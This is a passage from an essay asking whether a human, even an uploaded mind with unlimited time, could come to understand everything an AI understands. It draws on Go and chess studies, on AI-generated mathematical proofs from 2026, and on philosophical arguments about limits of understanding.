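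The question excludes such changes, but Clark and Chalmers give a reason to doubt that this is fair. They imagine modules that people could plug into their brains, such as one for extra short-term memory, and say that thinking with a module would be just as much the person's own thinking as if it had always been there. In their view, the skull does not mark an important boundary. The upload has no skull, and their brain and notebook are both data on a computer. Engineers could make the notebook as quick to consult as a memory, so it is unclear why the question should allow a notebook of any size but forbid one extra place in working memory.

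A larger notebook and an extra place in working memory affect different limits. The notebook lets the upload keep more ideas, but the upload can still relate only about four at once. A large part of the thought experiment's purpose is to find out whether people can get round that limit by learning. An extra place in working memory would not help answer this, because it would raise the limit itself.

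Suppose engineers add one slot to the upload's working memory every year. Nearly everyone would agree that the upload is the same person after the first change, and nobody could name a later year when that person stopped existing. After a thousand years, the upload can relate about a thousand ideas at once and understands everything the AI understands.

The uploaded person could come to understand the AI, provided that they survived all the changes, but they might by then have a very different mind. A newborn cannot understand arithmetic, but the adult it becomes can, because its brain has grown and developed as well as learned. We would not conclude from this that a newborn's brain is enough for arithmetic. In the same way, the upload's success would show what a human being can become without settling what a human mind can understand.

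Temporary changes would be more informative. Suppose the upload adds twenty places to their working memory, studies the AI's theory until they understand it, and groups its ideas into chunks. Engineers then remove the extra places. If the upload can still explain the theory and answer new what-if questions, an ordinary human brain can hold it, and the difficulty was only in learning it. The AI could then look for lessons that would lead an unaltered upload to the same chunks.

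If the upload's understanding disappeared along with the extra places, the theory might be too large for a human mind, or the upload might have learned it with 24 places and never needed to find chunks that fit into four. The upload would have to try again with the ideas grouped differently before anyone could call this a hard plateau.

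## How well do people learn what AI systems have already found?

Nobody can test an upload yet, but people already study what AI systems have found. In board games, researchers can measure whether this makes players better. In mathematics, AI systems produced hundreds of new proofs in 2026, and experts have only begun to work through them.

### Go players after AlphaGo

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, and players still discuss it. Professionals have trained with similar programs ever since.

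Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a superhuman Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They found that professionals made significantly better decisions after such programs appeared. Professionals also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves were more likely to be good than before.

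According to Scientific American, the researchers found that memorising the programs' moves could not fully explain players' improvement and was unlikely to explain their new moves. The researchers claim only that AI "may have" improved people's play, which is sensible because other things also changed over those years. A player can also choose better moves without knowing why they are better. For example, someone might start invading corners early because the programs do, and win more games, but be unable to say when the invasion would be a mistake.

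### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to chess champions

A later study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), came closer to a direct test. The researchers took particular ideas from AlphaZero, an AI system that had learned chess entirely by playing against itself, and tried to teach them to people.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The program also explores possible continuations and chooses the best one it finds. The researchers compared the numbers along the best continuation with those along worse ones, and looked for a combination of these numbers that was higher at every step of the best continuation.

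Suppose the list had only three numbers. The best continuation gives (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 6, 1), while a worse one gives (4, 3, 1) and then (5, 2, 1). The second number is higher in the best continuation both times, so it might stand for something the plan increases, such as control of space. The real lists have thousands of numbers, and the researchers preferred combinations that used as few as possible. They called each combination a concept.

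Most of the concepts the researchers found this way were no use for teaching. For each concept, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move less than 20 per cent of the time in positions illustrating that concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not consistently account for them better than human games did, which would leave about 175 of every 10,000 concepts.

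Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles on three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
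| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because the study had so few players and puzzles. They found that the weaker program learned more from positions illustrating a concept than from random ones, but they describe no similar comparison for the grandmasters, such as a control group who studied other AlphaZero games. The players may have improved partly because they noticed that the answers tended to be strange moves and started looking for them. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with champions, who look for unusual ideas anyway.

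In one of the puzzles, most players would move White's bishop to e3, a good central square. AlphaZero first moves it further, to g5, where Black can drive it back to e3 by advancing a pawn to h6. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, so the detour helps White even though it looks like a waste of time. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and have the better position. If the pawn had stayed where it was, the same sacrifice would lose. A player who can say this has explained the move and answered a what-if question about it.

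The concept behind the puzzle is harder to explain. In another puzzle on the same concept, White prepares to sacrifice a pawn near its own king. The researchers concede that it may not be clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. The player may have learned an idea that nobody can yet put into words, or may have been lucky. The study is therefore better evidence that strong players can learn to use some of AlphaZero's ideas than that they understand them.

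It is also weak evidence about the concepts that the researchers threw out. They taught people only concepts that another program had already learned from examples, which were therefore likely to be teachable. People may still have been able to learn the other 97.6 per cent, since the researchers had tested those concepts only on a program. Many of the rejected concepts may also have been familiar already or have applied to only one position.

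Other evidence suggests that strong chess programs rely on ideas unlike human ones. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, inside a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify these concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the network's early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers, which drive its best play. But people may still be able to learn concepts that are missing from human chess books, as some of the AlphaZero results suggest.

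The champions had little time and saw only a few puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues think that unlimited time might lead to deeper insights. They also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why their plans fail. An upload could do this for centuries. So the five concepts on which scores did not rise are no evidence of a hard limit on what people can learn.

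### What a formal proof certifies

A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean, which breaks the argument into steps small enough for a program to verify. Nobody has to understand the proof for this to work, just as a student can confirm every line of the proof about odd numbers without seeing why they add up to squares.

A Lean proof of a hard theorem can have millions of lines. When a program has checked them all, mathematicians know the theorem is true but may still want to know why, as they did with the four-colour theorem.

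Lean also checks a proof only against the statement someone typed in. For example, if someone enters 3 and 5 as natural numbers, Lean takes 3 − 5 to be 0, because natural numbers cannot be negative. Anyone who forgets this may end up with a valid proof of the wrong claim. A person therefore has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem, though this is usually much less work than reading the proof.

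### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The manuscripts belong to 372 families of related results and came from a test in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Each result took, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

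*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. It found that 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. OpenAI warned that results without a complete Lean proof might contain errors. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that even the Lean statements matched the original problems.

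By then OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research at this level. None of the three withdrawn proofs had a Lean version, according to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). These corrections came quickly, but people can find a mistake in one step of a proof without understanding the rest.

Experts also quickly understood what some of the results claimed. One concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The Riemann hypothesis implies that none of these zeros has a real part greater than ½. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a region that gets thinner higher up the plane. The new manuscript claims to rule them out wherever the real part is greater than 7/8, which is a strip of constant width. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers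 University, explained this on social media and said that a person who had done it would deserve an instant Fields Medal. But a mathematician can explain why a theorem matters before learning how its proof works.

Some of the manuscripts were very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found that one of his favourite problems was among those solved and tried to read the paper. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

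His reaction could mean that the idea was difficult, or only that the model had explained it badly. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the families, and readers could not question the model that wrote the proofs. The upload could ask a cooperative AI to explain a step again or try a simpler case, and so would have a much better chance of understanding.

Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen Fields Medal winners have warned that AI companies' rush to solve problems might undermine the purpose of mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) welcomed the results themselves. He had no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas "if and when" they understood them, and gave this as a reason to keep human understanding central to mathematics. OpenAI said it would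 fund workshops and conferences on understanding the major results.

### When the certificate and the paper disagree

Mathematicians have had slightly longer to study an earlier result from OpenAI. On 8 September the company released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations that describe how fluids flow. It came with a written paper and a Lean proof.

Four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a correct solution. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

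The mismatch probably does not threaten the theorem, but it matters a lot to anyone trying to learn why the theorem is true, because the argument people could read was not the one a computer had checked. A mathematician who spent September studying the paper might have been learning an argument with a gap, and the certificate would have given them false confidence in it. Hansen's team had to compare the ideas in the two versions to discover the mismatch, and that takes more understanding than running the checker.

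### Proofs that experts accept without fully understanding

On 26 October OpenAI announced another result on the Yang–Mills problem. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known forces, but mathematicians had never shown that it has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI said its model had done this but had not solved the second half of the problem, which concerns the masses of the particles the theory predicts.

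A committee of five outside physicists examined the proof and said on 10 November that they were satisfied with it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked whether the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponded to the actual problem. The committee wrote of the 1,147-page version in ordinary language that "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

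This is a clear case of experts accepting a proof they don't fully understand, but they did not say they were incapable of understanding it. They would have had to read more than 75 pages a day to finish it between the announcement and their verdict. Nobody outside the committee could try to understand it better then, because the committee had not yet released the written proof.

There is also some reason to think that people could learn this proof. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban, a researcher at Rutgers, developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, called Balaban's programme very complicated but saw no obvious obstacle in it. He believes that "if there had been ten Balabans", they would have completed it by the 1990s. If he is right, the AI succeeded largely by doing a lot of difficult work of a kind that people already knew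 how to do.

The most extreme case came on 20 November, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that he published 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed every step.

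Mathematicians could confirm the steps of Claude's proof in a day, but expected to spend months looking for its ideas. According to Understanding AI, the proof's length and rough state made it impossible to say whether it contained ideas useful elsewhere. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant subjects. If Claude's proof contains such an idea, someone still has to find and explain it.

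The number of lines is a poor guide to how hard that will be. If each line carries about 40 bits of information, an upload who takes in 10 bits a second could read all 17 million in a little over two years. Anthropic used AI agents in September to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had some 13 million lines, though mathematicians have understood a proof of that theorem since the 1990s. Formal proofs are long partly because they spell out everything a human reader would take for granted.

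Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, announced a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis hours after Alpöge's. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote the 900-page draft without AI, and mathematicians were still checking it. If it is correct, people can understand at least one reason why the hypothesis is true. They might still not understand Claude's proof, since two proofs of the same theorem can rely on different ideas.

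### How long mathematicians usually take

People have also written proofs that nobody fully understands. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetries, much as the primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. Mathematicians spent many years classifying them in a proof that runs to tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine reports that no human had understood the whole proof. In November 2026 Axiom Math, a startup, announced that it had used AI to translate the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and had found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

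People wrote every part of this proof, so it became too much for one person without any strange ideas. An upload with unlimited time could presumably learn the parts one after another, but seeing the classification as a single explanation would depend on being able to group those parts into chunks that fit in working memory. The same may be true of the Yang–Mills proof.

Even a much shorter proof can take years to confirm. In 2013 Harald Helfgott claimed to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes (for example, 11 = 3 + 3 + 5). The first version had some problems, and his argument grew to more than 500 pages. A formal check confirmed it only in November 2026. Since that took 13 years, it means very little that experts had not absorbed hundreds of AI proofs within a few weeks.

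In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. Mathematicians have had longer to absorb this result than any other AI result. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. The four corners of a unit square, for example, give four such pairs. Erdős thought that, for large numbers of points, the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found that it could grow faster than that.

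OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that by August the disproof had "already inspired further developments" in both subjects. Using an idea in new cases is part of understanding it, so this is a good sign that people had learned something from the AI within about three months. The evidence is weaker because it comes from the company that built the model, and because it is unclear how much of the later work people did themselves.

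A disproof may also be easier to learn from than a long proof, because people can study the example that breaks the conjecture. Only 78 of the 372 results that OpenAI released in October were counterexamples. Most of the others were general proofs, and to understand one of those, a person has to see why the result holds in every case.

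## Who has to prove what?

One side of the dispute claims that a human with unlimited time and tools could come to understand everything an AI can understand. The other claims that an AI can understand something no human could, even with unlimited time and tools. Each claim denies the other, so exactly one of them is true. Anyone who asserts either claim needs a reason for it, and only someone who says they don't know is exempt. People on both sides nevertheless tend to treat their own claim as the default and ask their opponents for a proof.

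### What would settle the matter

The claim that humans could understand everything has the same form as the Collatz conjecture, that every starting number eventually leads to 1. Anyone who doubts this for 27 can check by working through the steps. If some other number never reached 1, mathematicians couldn't show this just by not reaching 1 so far, because it might still turn up later. They would need a proof, for instance that the sequence had entered a loop that doesn't include 1.

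If an upload learns one of the AI's theories, that proves a human can understand that theory, but it doesn't prove anything about the others. If the upload fails to learn it for a million years, that doesn't prove a human can't, because they might succeed the year after. If the AI stopped learning, the upload could in principle work through everything it understood and prove that a human can match that AI, but nobody could do this for every AI that might ever exist.

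Nobody has proved that there is a limit to what an uploaded human could understand, or that there isn't one. To prove that there is a limit, someone would have to show what understanding a theory requires and why no human mind could do it. We can prove a limit for the ten-state machine that loses track of brackets, because we know exactly how the machine works and what the task requires. To prove that there is no limit for humans, someone would have to explain how people come to understand things and show that this process can reach whatever an AI understands.

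Deutsch's version of the claim is easier to refute because it covers every healthy person. As Patel suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast, it would be false if adults with very poor literacy were incapable of explaining quantum computing. But Patel would have to show that they could never learn to do so. Even that would not refute the claim that the most capable people could match an AI.

### Name the limit

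Deutsch's followers ask their critics what the limit on human understanding is and where it comes from. In one online exchange, a follower asked for an argument that there are things a "universal explainer" could never understand. Nobody could give one, because a universal explainer can by definition understand anything that has an explanation. The follower also asked why anyone should think that people are not universal explainers, which is a fairer question.

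Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity*. He thinks believing in a realm that only superhuman minds could explain is as arbitrary as appealing to the supernatural, and he compares such a realm to the Greek myth of Persephone, whose yearly stay in the underworld brought winter.

This is a good objection to anyone who uses the limit to explain a particular event. If a bridge collapses and somebody says the cause is beyond human understanding, they could have said the same about any other event. But people who believe in a limit can accept that every part of the world has an explanation. They think an AI could have explanations that people cannot grasp, just as people have explanations that chimpanzees cannot grasp.

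Boudry and colleagues set a harder task for people who believe human understanding has a limit. They ask for proof, for every alleged mystery, that no possible combination of mind-extending devices would bring people any closer to a solution. Nobody could prove this by trial and error, because twenty devices already allow more than a million combinations, and the proof must also cover devices not yet invented.

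A general proof can rule out infinitely many possibilities. The halting problem proof, for example, shows that no program anyone could write can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. That proof relies on an exact definition of a program, but nobody has an equally exact definition of understanding, or of everything that might help people achieve it.

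The demand also requires more than is needed to show that the upload's understanding has a limit. Boudry and colleagues think a community can understand something that none of its members could understand alone, and they doubt that any single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson. Such a community might therefore understand a theory that one upload could not.

They also argue that McGinn's position undermines itself. To know that people will never explain consciousness, he would need to know what consciousness is, how the human mind works and why the two do not match. But by his own account, people cannot know what consciousness is.

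This objection is strong against someone who is certain that people can never solve a particular mystery. It is weaker against someone who says only that some truths are probably beyond people, without claiming to know which ones or why. Boudry and colleagues accept that nobody can completely rule this out, and they call such pessimism premature rather than false.

### Universal singers and universal jumpers

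A critic of Deutsch answered his followers with a parody. If somebody claimed that humans can sing any possible song, or that they are "universal jumpers" who can jump to any height, nobody would expect everyone else to disprove it.

The parody shows that a claim to unlimited ability needs support like any other claim. But it also shows what a good case for a limit looks like. We know why people can't jump over a house. The height of a jump depends on how much energy the leg muscles can deliver in a fraction of a second, and no amount of training brings that close to enough.

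People who think human understanding has a limit can also point to a possible cause, which is that people can relate only about four items at once. But they have not shown that chunking and notebooks always fail to get around this. Until they do, they have a plausible reason to expect a limit, but a much weaker case than the one against universal jumping.

The same critic complained that Deutsch credits people with abilities they have never shown. A defender replied that people on the African savannah could not have built a nuclear reactor, yet they had the potential, as their descendants proved. The critic answered that running half the way does not mean you have won the race. The defender is right that people can have an ability long before they use it. But building reactors proves only that people had the potential to build them, and the critic is right that this leaves open whether people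 can understand everything.

### An argument that wins by definition

A recent essay on another forum tries to settle the question by defining intelligence as eight ways of coping with incomplete information, limited resources and conflicting demands. It argues that there is no ninth, and that anyone who believes in a higher kind of intelligence has to prove it exists. On this view, a proof that no other mathematician could follow is not a superior proof. If an AI could never explain its output to people, even with unlimited time, that output might be noise but would not be intelligent.

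Suppose, though, that an AI designs drugs using a theory that people never manage to learn. Other AI systems learn the theory from the first, answer what-if questions about it and use it to design drugs for new diseases, and the patients recover. The essay's argument implies that these systems are not showing intelligence. It also implies that the people in Nagel's example who never develop beyond the age of nine would be right to call general relativity noise. We could use another word for what the AI systems share, but we would still want to know whether people could share it too.

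Even if the list of eight were complete, it would not settle the question. A machine with a hundred states performs the same kinds of operation as one with ten, but it can check brackets nested far more deeply.

### A suspicious coincidence

Believers in universality also have something to explain. A commenter in the forum discussion *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible* compared two hypotheses. One is that general intelligence has only one level, which happens to be exactly the level early humans needed to build farming societies. The other is that it has many levels, and humans became more intelligent until they could farm. The commenter thought that a single level would require a "contingent miracle".

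Suppose that minds could have any level of intelligence from 1 to 100, and that farming requires level 37. Evolution raises a species' level slowly, over hundreds of thousands of years. When the species reaches level 37, it starts to farm, and within about ten thousand years it has universities and computers. That is too little time for evolution to raise its level much further. A species that has just invented AI should therefore expect to be near level 37, and there is no reason to think the level farming requires is the highest possible.

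Bostrom makes a similar point when he calls humans probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". The forum post *How minimal is our intelligence?* questions how much the timing of civilisation depended on intelligence. People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, so a harsh climate or a thin population may have held them back. If so, humans may be some way above the minimum intelligence needed for farming. That would count against Bostrom's remark but would barely affect the coincidence argument, because a species at level 45 is not at the top either.

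In *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, the philosopher Thomas Hofweber (2016) gives a version of the argument that does not depend on history. He asks whether humans could in principle represent every fact in thought or language. He ignores limits of time and memory, as the upload thought experiment does. For example, nobody could state the distance between every pair of the roughly 10²⁴ grains of sand on Earth, but only because it would take too long.

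If people could represent every fact, the world's facts would exactly match what human minds can represent. These are two very different things, so Hofweber thinks we should ask why they would match. The world has shaped human minds, which explains why people get some things right, but not why they could represent everything. The match would be unsurprising if the world depended on human minds, but electrons existed before people did. Without an explanation, he says, we should expect that there are facts people can't represent.

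Hofweber's argument is about all facts, some of which might be beyond AI systems too. He also comes to doubt the argument later in the chapter. It assumes, roughly, that "all the facts" refers to a collection of things that exists independently of human language. He finds "good, but not conclusive" reason to reject this assumption, and he thinks that if it is false, there are probably no facts that humans cannot represent.

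### Staircase lights

Believers in universality can reply that there is no coincidence, because universality is a threshold rather than a point on a scale. To see how this could work, suppose a box holds only two kinds of electrical part. One gives a signal when both of its inputs are on, and the other gives a signal when at least one of them is. However many of these you connect, switching on another input can never turn the output off, so you cannot make an ordinary staircase light, which is lit when exactly one of its two switches is on.

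Once you add whatever new part you need to make the staircase light, you can also reverse a signal, because leaving one of the light's switches on permanently makes the light do the opposite of the other switch. You can then make a lamp with any number of switches follow any pattern. You build a circuit to detect each combination of switches that should light the lamp, then connect these circuits so that any one of them can light it. If the parts in a box are enough to make a staircase light, they are therefore enough to make every pattern.

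Farming societies may likewise have needed people who could guess at explanations, criticise them and pass them on in language. If this ability has no upper limit, the first species to have it could understand anything, and it is no surprise that the same species built the first cities.

Another commenter in *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible* supported this idea by asking what is to dogs as dogs are to humans. The commenter argued that fish do not find dogs incomprehensible, because fish do not comprehend anything, so there is no series of minds in which each is incomprehensible to the one below. But a single past step up in comprehension is poor evidence that there could never be another.

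The threshold reply removes the coincidence only if understanding works like the box of parts. Mathematicians have proved the result about circuits, but nobody has proved anything similar about minds. Even with the right kinds of part, you need enough of them, and some patterns for 500 switches would take more parts than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The upload has unlimited storage but limited working memory. If chunking cannot always make up for this limit, we would again have to explain the coincidence that a working memory large enough for farming was also large enough for every theory an AI could have.

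The threshold might also be one that only some people reach. One commenter thought that some people may be unable to handle symbols reliably enough to get from one equation to the next. If so, the threshold reply would explain only why some people could match an AI.

Miles (2024), in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, answers the coincidence argument differently. Following the biologist John Maynard Smith, he treats human intelligence as the result of a rare evolutionary transition comparable to the origin of sexual reproduction, rather than a point on a range that includes apes. He argues that natural selection stopped making people more intelligent once culture allowed them to live in very large groups. He expects the same to happen to any other species that reaches this stage, and concludes that no evolved mind could be much more intelligent than ours.

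Miles's premise is doubtful, because natural selection did not stop when culture began. For example, the ability of adults to digest milk spread after people started keeping cattle. Even if he is right about intelligence, he has only explained why evolution stops at our level, and engineers who build an AI do not have to stop there. His account also supports the coincidence argument, since it implies that evolution leaves a species at about the lowest level of intelligence that culture requires.

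### The missing example

Believers in universality may ask for an example of a truth that no human could grasp. Nobody can give one, because anyone who could explain it would have grasped it. A commenter in *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible* who believed in such truths wrote, "I can't exhibit to you specifically what it is for obvious reasons".

We can give examples of facts that other animals cannot represent. In *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis* (2017), a blog post for Oxford University Press, Hofweber notes that a squirrel cannot represent the fact that there is an economic crisis in Greece. He suggests that a creature with a brain the size of a truck might be able to give similar examples of facts that we cannot represent.

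People can also prove that something exists without being able to give an example. Every sentence is a finite string of symbols, so all possible sentences could be put in an endless numbered list, shortest first. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that no such list can contain all the real numbers, which include every endless decimal. So there are more real numbers than sentences to describe them, and nobody can pick out an example of a real number that has no description of its own. The proof shows that a limit can exist without an example. But an AI that uses finite sentences has the same limit, so the proof is no reason to think that AI systems understand more than people.

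Hofweber uses the whole numbers to explain why people might not notice that anything was missing. If you add, subtract or multiply whole numbers, you always get another whole number. Someone who did nothing else might think there were no other numbers. But they could run into a question with no answer, such as which number gives 1 when you double it.

A truth beyond human understanding might leave a similar trace, especially if an AI understood it. The AI could use it to get results that people could check, and could even give people a word for the idea. Hofweber imagines aliens who give us their word "wallereanesfsa", which we could then use in true sentences without understanding them. By his test, a truth is beyond us in principle if a being who had mastered our language could not communicate it to us, however hard it tried.

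### What the evidence could show

Bayes's rule is the standard way to update a probability given new evidence. It compares how likely the evidence would be if each claim were true. The figures below are made up to show how the rule works.

Suppose that someone is undecided and gives a 50% probability to there being a limit. They then learn that nobody has ever displayed a truth that no human can grasp. If there are such truths, nobody could display one, and if there are none, there is nothing to display. The evidence has a probability of 1 either way, so the new probability of a limit is

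(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5.

It stays at 50%, and the missing example should not change anyone's mind.

A different kind of evidence could change the probability that there is a limit. Suppose AI systems use some result for decades, everyone can see that it works, and experts never manage to explain it, even with the AI's help. Say the chance of this is 30% if there is a limit and 10% if there is not. Then in 200 possible worlds, 100 with a limit and 100 without, the unexplained result turns up in 30 of those with a limit and 10 of those without. So 30 of the 40 worlds where it turns up have a limit, and the probability of a limit rises from 50% to 75%.

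If no such result turned up, that would be evidence against a limit. It would leave 70 worlds with a limit and 90 without, so the probability of a limit would fall to about 44%. Believers in a limit can therefore excuse the lack of an example that people understand, but they should expect some results that people can use but cannot explain.

The evidence is only three times as likely if there is a limit, because experts can also fail for decades when there is none. Doctors gave patients aspirin for more than 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. The ratio should be higher if other AI systems quickly learned the explanation from lessons that left every person stuck at the same point. It should be lower for a limit on the upload than for a limit on people with ordinary lives, because a few decades is very little compared with unlimited time. None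 of the AI proofs of 2026 is evidence of this kind yet, because mathematicians have had only weeks or months to study most of them.

The argument over the burden of proof is partly a disagreement about how probable a limit is before considering the evidence. Someone who finds the coincidence argument convincing might start with an 80% probability that there is a limit, and the unexplained result would raise it to 92%. Someone who accepts the threshold reply might start at 20% and reach only 43%. A second result of the same kind would raise these probabilities to 97% and 69%, but only if it were independent of the first. If people failed to understand both results because the same AI had explained them badly, the second would add very little evidence.
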